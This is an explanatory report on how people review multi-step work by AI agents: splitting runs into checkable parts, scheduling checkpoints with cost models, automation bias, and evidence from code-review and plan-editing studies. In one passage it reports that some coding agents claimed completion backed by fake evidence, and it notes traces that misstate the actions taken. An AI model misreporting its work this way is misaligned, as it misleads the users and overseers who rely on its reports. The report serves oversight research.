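# Human review of multi-step work done by AI agents: how to divide it, when to check it and what to show the reviewer

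## What does it mean for a person to review an AI-run workflow?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, each action depending on what came before. An agent asked to reconcile last month's invoices may open files, fill in a spreadsheet, look up bank payments and send an email before anyone sees a result. Agents make mistakes, so their users commonly keep a "human in the loop", someone who can check the work and stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. Review is the part of oversight in which a person looks at a particular piece of work and decides whether to accept it.

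Nobody can review every action in a long chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is.

### Terms and a running example

A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to final result. It consists of steps, each a single action such as a click, a command or a file edit. The trace is the viewable record of the run, containing all or some of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons, screenshots and outputs. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent products and found three common layouts. Some products list the steps and link each to a screenshot, some embed the log in the screenshots with a slider to move through them, and some offer only a playback of screenshots with no log. A trace can also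 be inaccurate. When the same researchers watched eight people use agents, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken. In one travel booking, the list showed 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops so that a person can check the work so far. An approval gate is a rule, enforced by the software, that blocks a given action until someone approves it. A snapshot is a saved state of files or data that a system can return to. Much software also calls a saved state a "checkpoint", but this report uses that word only for stops where a person reviews the work, because stopping and saving can each happen without the other.

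Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an agent 60 scanned invoices. The agent reads them, builds a spreadsheet of suppliers, dates and amounts, matches the rows to bank records, resolves the mismatches and emails the totals to the firm's accountant. (One of Zhou and colleagues' test tasks was very similar.) At five steps per invoice, the run takes about 300 steps. The owner could review it at four points.

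One time to review a workflow is before the run starts, when there is only a plan. The owner might read that the agent will treat any payment within 5% of an invoice as a match, and object. Objecting at this stage takes a minute, and there is nothing to undo. But a plan cannot show that the agent will read 1,700 as 7,100 on invoice 23, and reviewers can rely on it too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

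A checkpoint could come once the spreadsheet exists and before matching begins. The owner compares the rows with the scans and, if an amount was misread, corrects one cell. If the error were missed, it would produce a false mismatch, which the agent might then try to resolve by changing a correct record.

Approval of a single action suits the email. The approver only has to decide whether to send these totals to this address now, and the decision matters because nobody can reliably recall a sent email. But the approver sees a few totals and not the 60 amounts behind them, so approving the email is a weak check on the spreadsheet.

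Finally, the owner can wait to review the work until it is finished. The owner can then inspect everything, including errors that have led to other errors, but has to work backwards to find where things went wrong. According to Zhou and colleagues, most current agents leave review until the end. Seven of their eight participants disliked this.

### Why the length of a run matters

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody repairs errors, a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. With p = 0.9, ten steps succeed about 35% of the time. With p = 0.99, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, but the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps, and a 300-step invoice run would finish without an error about 5% of the time. To finish 300 steps without an error nine times in ten, the agent would have to average no more than about one error per 2,850 steps.

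The formula is useful as a warning, but it forecasts poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents it as "only a baseline", and each of its assumptions fails in practice. Even the assumption that one error ruins the whole result is too strict for some work. One misread invoice, for example, makes its own row and the totals wrong but leaves the other 59 rows intact.

Agents repair some of their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzed coding agents that work through a command line and found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, the agent reacted to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed results or completion and backed the claim with fake evidence. A reviewer therefore cannot take the agent's closing message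 as proof that it fixed its errors.

Fixing only some of an agent's errors may help little. Among the 727 traces with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These are correlations, and hard tasks probably produce both more errors and fewer recoveries, so the gap overstates what repair alone would achieve.

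A small model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows how recovery reduces failure. A run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. For example, suppose q = 0.03, b = 0.05, and a run cannot both recover and fail in the same step. Without recovery, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If half of the contaminated runs recover at each step, that share rises to about 77%. A human check is one way to raise the recovery probability r.

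Errors also cluster. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needed no planning, only repeated dictionary lookups and a running sum. Accuracy per step fell during the run, partly because earlier errors in the record made new ones more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed this effect too, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) recounts. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They concede that the correctness of a step is partly subjective in such tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents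 More Reliable* (2026) measures clustering with a "stickiness ratio", which is the chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step divided by the chance that it is wrong after a correct one.

At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than p^N predicts, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors on average. If one step in 100 were wrong on average, and a wrong step made the next one wrong half the time, about 60% of 100-step runs would contain no error, against 37% if errors were independent. The runs with errors would contain 2.5 on average instead of 1.6. A reviewer who finds an error therefore has good reason to look closely at the neighbouring steps.

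### Four measures of a good review

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer stops. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. Time is the number of minutes people spend on the review. Calibrated confidence means that the reviewer's certainty matches their record, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence are right.

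A bad review can easily satisfy any one of these. The table uses invented figures for a spreadsheet of 60 invoices in which six rows are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Time | Stated confidence, and share of verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every row | 6 of 6 | 54 of 54 | 1 minute | 100%, and 10% |
| Approves every row | 0 of 6 | 0 of 54 | 1 minute | 90%, and 90% |
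| Redoes the whole job by hand | 6 of 6 | 0 of 54 | 5 hours | 100%, and 100% |
| Compares rows with scans | 5 of 6 | 3 of 54 | 1 hour | 95%, and 93% |

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. One who approves everything is fast and never blocks sound work, and is also perfectly calibrated if they give each row a 90% chance of being correct and nine rows in ten are. A reviewer who redoes the whole job reaches flawless verdicts, but then there is no reason to use an agent.

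A reviewer who demands less evidence before stopping a row will catch more wrong rows but also reject more sound ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, which means deciding from uncertain cues whether something is there. To improve either the catch rate or the false rejection rate without worsening the other, the reviewer needs better cues or more skill in reading them. False alarms also make up a larger share of stops when errors are rarer. If only one row in 60 were wrong, and the reviewer in the last line of the table kept the same two rates, about four in five of that reviewer's stops would be false alarms.

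Reviewers' confidence and visible effort are poor substitutes for their catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks provided. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

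Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often only with something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Targeted checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and participants misread that evidence in five of them. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 where they did not. Some of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect once it was found, so five more minutes of looking would not necessarily have saved the rest. The overall catch rate should not be applied to other work, because the tasks were short, the defects were planted, and the share resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

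Outside an experiment, the catch rate is hard to know because errors that everyone missed are not counted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking several measures, including approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each item, how often reviewers override the agent, and how many deliberately planted errors they detect. Planted errors give the most direct evidence. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

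### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

People who study pilots and plant operators studied this second kind of reviewer long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, or to take its silence as a sign that all is well, instead of checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found errors of omission and commission. The owner makes an error of omission by overlooking a missing invoice because the agent flagged nothing, and an error of commission by accepting a wrong match despite having the bank statement to hand. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complacency, a related weakening of attention, appears when other tasks compete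 with the monitoring.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can copy figures without taking them in. A more basic problem, she argued, is that a company installs automation because it outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is performing properly.

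Unlike a quiet control panel, an agent's trace usually contains too much to read, but reviewers' attention seems to lapse in a similar way. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so this result is only a hint. Repeated approval requests can also make reviewers less careful (approval fatigue), and long reliance on automation can erode the skills they need.

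*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias, interpret that output, override it and stop the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and assigns people to oversee it, largely controls workload and other conditions that contribute to the bias.

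## How should the work be split into parts a person can check?

A part is a group of steps that yields one result a person can check. When the agent reads the 60 invoices, for example, the result is a spreadsheet that the owner can compare with the scans. Most ways of dividing a run don't give the reviewer such a result. A batch of 50 consecutive clicks, for instance, may end halfway through an invoice.

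### What makes a part checkable

Each part should have one purpose. If the agent reads the amounts and also changes the ones that look odd, an owner who finds 1,700 on the scan and 7,100 in the row cannot tell whether the agent misread the figure or changed it. The owner also needs to see the inputs beside the output. Without the scans, the owner can only judge whether an amount looks plausible, as 7,100 does.

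Someone has to state what counts as correct before the check. If the standard is only "The spreadsheet is accurate", the agent and the owner can disagree about whether the amounts should include tax. A more specific standard, such as "Each row gives the supplier, the date and the total including tax, as printed", settles most disputes in advance.

The check must also take less effort than redoing the work. Comparing a row with a scan is quick, but some results have no quick check. If the agent reports that no supplier sent a duplicate invoice this year, the reviewer can confirm it only by searching the invoices again. The owner can sometimes fix this by asking for a different result, such as a list of all invoices sorted by supplier and amount, which would put any duplicates next to each other.

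The work should be split so that the owner can see an error in the part where it occurs. If the agent opens the bank file for the wrong month, the file looks fine, and the mistake shows up only later, as dozens of mismatches. If the agent also reports the first and last dates in the file, the owner can spot the mistake immediately.

### Three ways to divide the invoice run

The owner could approve every click, read only the final email, or check the work in five parts: the rows read from the scans, the matches with bank payments, the resolved mismatches, the totals and the draft email. The table shows what a reviewer could see in each case.

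| Error | Every click | Five parts | Final email only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent types 7,100 for 1,700 | Visible briefly, if the scan is open too | Visible when the owner compares rows with scans | Hidden inside a total |
| The agent skips an invoice | Hidden, because there is no click to look at | Visible as 59 rows for 60 scans | Hidden |
| The agent matches a payment to the wrong invoice from the same supplier | Easy to miss among similar clicks | Visible in the list of matches | Hidden, because the totals stay the same |
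| The accountant wanted totals without tax | Hidden | Visible if the stated standard covers tax | Visible to a reader who remembers the request |
| The email has the wrong address | Visible | Visible | Visible |

Approving every click does little to catch omissions or errors that only a comparison of several items would reveal, although it looks like the strictest option. It is also slow, since 300 approvals at ten seconds each take 50 minutes, almost as long as the hour the example allowed for comparing every row with its scan. Reading the email takes a minute but catches little except a wrong address or a misunderstood request. The five parts work best here because each one ends in something the owner can check against a source, though they would work less well if the agent only counted the matches instead of listing them.

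### What happened when researchers divided the work

Making an AI's work easier to see does not guarantee that people find more errors. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues asked 18 people experienced in data analysis with Python to solve six tasks, two with each of three AI tools. A conversational tool attempted the whole task at once and then took follow-up requests. A "stepwise" tool showed one step at a time, with its code and the AI's editable assumptions. A "phasewise" tool laid out the whole task as editable assumptions, then a plan, then code.

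The researchers altered the tasks and data so that the AI would fail without help. In one task, it had to recognise that a brand name covered several sub-brands. Before the experiment, they ran every task ten times on each tool, and every run failed.

Participants felt more in control and found it easier to verify the results with the two tools that divided the work, but their performance did not clearly improve. In 31 of the 108 attempts, they declared the task finished while an error remained, and the experimenter gave a hint. This happened 13 times with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool, out of 36 attempts each. The trend favours smaller parts, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.61). The experiment, with 18 participants, was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Completion times did not differ significantly.

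Only seven attempts failed, but the experimenter pointed out errors that participants had missed, so that number is a poor measure of what people would catch alone. Participants also knew that their job was to find mistakes, and they used each tool for about half an hour. The tools ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. More recently, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a study that varied how people viewed an agent's finished runs.

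Some comments from the 2024 participants help explain why dividing the work can help less than expected. The AI sometimes overwrote a table instead of saving a new one, so the user could inspect only the table's final state. Several people responded by telling the AI to produce extra intermediate results just to check them. One felt less need to validate the answer after inspecting each step, which is dangerous unless the inspections were good.

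When a participant edited an early step, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits, so some people avoided early corrections. An agent that works in parts therefore needs a record of which later results depend on which earlier ones. If the owner corrects invoice 23, the agent should redo that invoice's match and the totals but leave the other 59 rows alone, and the owner should have to recheck only what changed.

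### Finding an error without reading everything

The eight people in the first study by Zhou and colleagues mostly looked for an agent's mistake by reading the history from beginning to end. A reviewer can search faster when steps are grouped into parts, and those parts into larger parts.

Suppose one step in a 300-step run is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A reviewer who reads from the start will read about 150 steps on average before finding it. If the run is divided into five parts, each with twelve groups of five steps, the reviewer can check the results of the parts until one is wrong, then the results of the groups inside it, then single steps. This takes at most 5 + 12 + 5 = 22 checks, and 12.5 on average. If the error persists in every later state of the work, the reviewer can instead check the state at step 150, then at step 75 or 225, and keep halving the range,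 which takes at most nine checks. Checking a group's result takes longer than checking a single step such as a click, so the saving in time is proportionally smaller than the saving in checks.

The method works only if an error inside a group shows in that group's result. Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files, lists the agent's actions under each step of its plan. Users can collapse the actions into a summary, which makes a long run easier to navigate, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that a summary of the overall process can hide errors in carrying it out. For example, "Read all 60 invoices" could hide a misread invoice. A summary that included the number of rows, the sum of the amounts and a list of illegible scans would give the owner something to check.

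### What code review shows about size

Programmers have reviewed one another's work in units for decades. The usual unit today is the pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the shared code. Older research suggested that large units are harder to review well. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) recounts that Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files.

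Changes written by AI are not always larger than those written by people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people and found that the agents' changes were typically smaller, although a smaller share of them was merged (76.8% against 82.8%). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in size among 196,212 pull requests at one software company. The median was 66 changed lines in those the company labelled as AI-written and 41 in the others. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at another large company. Of those asked, 47% said they encountered overly large changes at least half the time, and 60% thought this had become more common with AI, while 13% thought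 it had become less common.

Larger changes by agents seem to fare somewhat worse. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents, of which people had merged 71%. The unmerged ones had a modest tendency to be larger. A randomly chosen unmerged change would have more changed lines than a randomly chosen merged one about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. One maintainer who turned down a change wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) also found that larger changes were less likely to merge, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. Large changes also conflict more often with work others are doing at the same time, according to *AgenticFlict* (2026).

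Size is probably not the only cause of rejection. Hard tasks tend to need large changes, and people may reject the work because the agent did it badly. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, the number of files and directories in a change had no significant association with merging. The differences between agents were much bigger than the effect of size, with merge rates in Ehsani and colleagues' data ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. A change's purpose may matter more than its size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 pull requests by agents in Python projects. It found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than tasks that required broad knowledge of the context, which fits the criterion that each part should have a single purpose.

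All of these studies measure how often reviewers accept changes, which is a poor substitute for how often they catch errors. A reviewer may merge a small change because it is sound, or because it looks too small to worry about. Even a rejection may not reflect a judgement about the code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 unmerged changes and found that 38% had received no meaningful human attention.

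Dividing work also leaves the total amount to review unchanged. In the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, when developers adopted AI, the average size of their pull requests rose by about 37% and the average review time by about 12%. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. The rate at which developers later reversed changes remained flat, so this thinner review did no obvious damage, although that rate would not include errors that nobody noticed. Splitting each large change into five small ones would have made each review easier without giving reviewers more time.

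### The plan as a proposed division

An agent's plan is a proposal for how to divide the work, and a person can approve or change it before the agent starts. In Magentic-UI, for example, someone buying museum tickets can edit the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own websites instead of resellers. Zhou and colleagues describe Cocoa, a system for research tasks in which the user and the agent write the plan together and then share the work of carrying it out. It borrows its layout from computational notebooks, which are documents that mix text, code and results. Although Cocoa's users helped write the plan, they spent more time inspecting outputs than on any other kind of interaction, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

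Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood goal, because the plan shows how the agent interpreted the request and the owner knows what they meant. If the plan includes "add up the amounts including tax" and the accountant needs the amounts without tax, the owner can object immediately. Reviewing the plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, such as the misread amount on invoice 23.

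*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) assigned 248 people to four groups, which could edit the agent's plan, supervise its actions one by one, do both, or do neither. Everyone worked through six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent's initial plan was flawed in three of the six tasks.

Neither editing the plan nor supervising the actions reliably improved the results. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly with no human involvement, 47% when people could edit only the plan, 53% when they supervised only the actions, and 56% when they did both. These differences were not significant. Editing sometimes made plans worse. The three sound plans started with the top quality score of 5, but their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people had the chance to edit them. It might be safer for the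 reviewer to object to a step and the agent to propose a revision, so that the reviewer can compare the two versions, but the experiment did not test this.

One task shows that people can trust a plausible but flawed plan. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the agent's plan put both transactions in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it dropped one of the transactions. The task failed every time in the two groups that could not edit plans, yet only 11% and 20% of the people in those groups distrusted the plan. In the groups that could split the step in two, success rates were only 10% and 13%.

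Across the three flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants made the judgement that the researchers counted as correct, depending on the task and group. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The agent completed the credit card payment task correctly 78% of the time on its own despite an imperfect plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency task is better evidence, because its plan could not succeed as written.

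The researchers suspect that people trusted the plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". A tidy plan is weak evidence that the work will be good, since an agent can write the same plan before a good run and a bad one. The agent's process can also mislead people after the run. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

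Sound plans also failed in execution. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) ended with a wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but gave it a wrong value, such as an incorrect date or account number. In most of the rest, it failed to produce a valid action. In a task about a trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, supervising the actions raised success on this task from 6% to 23%. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but checking the plan would still not reveal the ones that remained.

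### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

The main objection to reviewing in parts is that correct parts can add up to a wrong result. Suppose the 60 invoices total 60,000, and the owner has agreed that a payment within 5% of an invoice counts as a match. If every supplier received 4% too little, each match would meet the standard and the firm would still owe 2,400. Parts can also be correct separately but incompatible. The agent might read some amounts in euros and others in dollars, exactly as printed, and then add the numbers correctly without converting them to one currency. Harm can also build up over several actions that the rules permit individually.

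Code reviewers meet this problem regularly. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed what it was meant to fix but broke the way people viewed their mail, which the team discovered only after adding the change to the shared code. Reviewers often have to look outside the unit in front of them. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on pull requests by agents and found that 6.5% named existing code that the change did not touch. The true share is probably higher, because the software that counted these references misses many of them.

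The remedy is to check the whole result separately against the original request, rather than against the plan, because the plan may already contain a misunderstanding. The owner might reread the message to the agent and write down what the accountant needs before opening the draft email. They could compare the spreadsheet's total with the total that left the bank account that month, which would reveal the missing 2,400. They could also follow three or four invoices from scan to email, looking for changes of currency, date or meaning between parts.

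None of the experiments above tested such a final check, so the case for it is based on reasoning. The check should take little effort because it does not repeat the comparison of every row. For the same reason, it cannot replace the earlier checks. Two misread amounts that cancel out would leave the total correct, and a sample of four invoices would probably miss both.

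## How often should the agent stop for a check?

Dividing the work gives the owner natural places to check it, but if the agent stops at every one, the owner may spend too much time answering it. If the agent stops too rarely, an early mistake can spoil an hour of work.

### A simple model

Suppose a run has N equal steps and the agent stops for a check after every L of them. Each step takes e seconds and each check takes c seconds. The agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The reviewer always notices when a block of L steps contains an error, and the agent then redoes the whole block.

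One attempt at a block takes Le + c seconds, including the check. The attempt succeeds with probability p^L, so the agent needs 1/p^L attempts on average. With N/L blocks, the expected time for the run is

T(L) = (N/L) × (Le + c) / p^L

The table gives the result for 12 steps of 10 seconds each, with checks of 30 seconds.

| The agent stops | Expected time, p = 0.95 | Expected time, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
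| After every step | 505 s | 485 s |
| After every 4 steps | 258 s | 219 s |
| After every 6 steps | 245 s | 191 s |
| Only at the end | 278 s | 169 s |

Checking every step is slow in both columns because the 12 checks alone take six minutes. At 95% reliability per step, the agent has a 54% chance of completing all 12 steps correctly, so a stop halfway saves more time in rework than it takes. At 99%, that chance is 89% and the extra stop takes more time than it saves, so a more reliable agent should stop less often.

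Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same formula and solve it for the best interval. If r is the time for a check divided by the time for a step, and b is −ln p, then

best L = ½ × (√(r² + 4r/b) − r)

In the example, r is 3, so the best interval is about 6 steps at 95% reliability, 16 at 99% and 53 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the interval grows roughly with the square root of r/(1 − p), so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors can work about ten times as long between checks.

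Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and the model got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work, and they counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. This confirms the arithmetic for a checker that never makes mistakes, but human reviewers do make them.

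The exact interval matters little. In the table, stopping every 4 steps takes only 5% longer than stopping every 6. If the formula puts a stop halfway through an invoice, the owner can move it to the end of that invoice, adding almost no time.

It matters more whether a longer block takes longer to check, as it does when the reviewer has to read every step. Zhao and colleagues show that when checking time is purely proportional to the length of the block, the best policy is to check after every step, because waiting saves no checking time. If a check takes 30 seconds plus 5 seconds per step, the best interval in the example falls from 6.3 steps to 5.3. Long intervals work better when the reviewer can judge a block by its result, for example by comparing a column of amounts with the scans.

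Short tasks rarely need a stop in the middle. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who delegated small tasks could rely on quick glances during the run or a review at the end. This is consistent with the model, in which one check at the end of a four-step run at 95% reliability gives an expected time of 86 seconds, and adding a stop in the middle raises it to 111.

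Engineers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) traces the placement of quality checks along production lines to the 1960s, and shows in its own model that even spacing is best when the stages are alike. Maintenance planners use "delay time" models to schedule inspections after a defect is likely to have arisen but before it causes a breakdown. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) credits these models to Christer in 1982. Computer scientists have a similar rule for saving snapshots of long calculations. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives Young's version, in which the best interval is about √(2Cμ), where C is the time to save a snapshot and μ is the average time between errors. The factor of 2 reflects the fact that a crash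 is noticed at once, so it wastes half an interval on average. An agent's silent error goes unnoticed until the next check and wastes the whole interval, so the agent's checks should be closer together.

### A model of how people repair a run

Redoing a whole block is wasteful if the reviewer can find the step that went wrong. Zhou and colleagues built a fuller model from a study in which eight people each tried five tasks with existing agents. Participants checked every step in one task and only the end result in the other four.

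In all 40 trials, participants compared the result with what they had expected (confirmation). In 35, they searched the history for the first mistake (diagnosis), which was harder because the agent's description often differed from what it had done. In 33, they told the agent how to fix the mistake (correction), and the agent then repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). Six of the eight participants said being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look.

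The model finds the stops that minimise the expected time for this cycle. Let V(i) be the least expected time still to come once the reviewer has confirmed everything up to step i. If the next stop is after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = time to confirm the state at j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j)
+ the sum, over each m from i+1 to j, of P(m is the first wrong step) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

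The chance that step m is the first wrong step is the product of the reliabilities of steps i+1 through m−1, times the chance that step m fails. Each step can have its own reliability and its own times. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next stops j.

A program finds the schedule by dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the run, where V(N) is zero, and works backwards, so it has already computed the values it needs for later steps. It can ignore correction time, because someone has to correct every error wherever the agent stops.

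Suppose a task has five steps with reliabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and that confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the reviewer has confirmed step 4, the only check left is at the end. That check takes 1 unit, and 15% of the time it reveals an error that takes 1 unit to inspect and 1 to redo, after which the reviewer must check again. The expected time remaining after step 4 is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.5 units. After step 3, checking only at the end takes about 2.4 units on average, while also checking after step 4 takes about 3.

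Repeating this back to the start puts the stops after steps 2 and 5, for an expected 7.5 units of checking and repair. Stopping after every step would cost 9.0 units, and checking only at the end 9.7. The early stop falls just after the two least reliable steps. (Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with these numbers, but the stops they show do not follow from the formula as printed.)

The schedule can change as evidence about the agent comes in. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating each reliability from a running tally of successes and failures (formally, a Beta distribution) that starts with benchmark results. If the tally starts at 9 successes in 10 and the next 20 steps are all correct, the estimate rises from 90% to 29/30, or about 97%. With the times in the simple model, the best interval would double from 4 steps to 8. Zhou and colleagues did not test this updating with people.

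An error that the reviewer misses counts as a success, so updating would give a careless reviewer fewer and fewer stops. A maximum interval between stops would limit the damage. *Cadence* (2026) describes an automated inspector for coding agents that uses such a maximum. Each time the agent needs only light advice, the inspector waits a few steps longer before the next inspection, up to the maximum. It returns to the shortest interval when the agent seriously misbehaves.

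### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent so that they could control its speed and errors. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12, or played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. The researchers assumed that it would get each step right 87.5%, 91% and 93% of the time, respectively. Everyone did each type of task twice, once with the scheduled stops and once with a check only at the end, and the agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

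The stops cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. The effect depended heavily on where the mistake was. The stops saved about 29% of the time for early mistakes and about 2% for those in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. This is because an early mistake that nobody notices until the end means redoing almost everything, while a late one leaves little to redo.

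Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the stops, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Each check took 38% less time on average, since participants had only the latest steps to consider.

The time saved in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Judging by the published statistics, the comparison covered 144 pairs of trials, three per participant, which seems to leave out the error-free trial that each person also did. At the assumed reliabilities, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra stops would only add time to those runs. If they added 20 seconds to each one, the average saving would fall from 36 seconds to about 17.

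The experiment also counted the agent's working time in full, as if the person had nothing else to do. That time made up 78% of the total. Someone who can do other work meanwhile should give it less weight. If the agent's time counts one-tenth as much as the reviewer's, a single check at the end is again best for the 12-step example at 95% reliability.

The experiment also did not show that the model chooses better places to stop than a simpler rule would, because the only alternative participants tried was a check at the end. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that their schedule was only slightly faster than the best policy of stopping at random points, which had about the same number of stops. When steps are alike, getting the number of stops roughly right seems to bring most of the benefit. Placement matters more when some steps are much less reliable than others. In another simulation,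 the model put stops closer together in a cluster of steps with 75% reliability than among the other steps, which had 90% or 95% reliability.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Both models assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty result. In the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. In three of these, all in Overcooked, people saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself. The other two were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as wrong. The agent had sometimes chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and neither model accounts for a result that is arguably fine.

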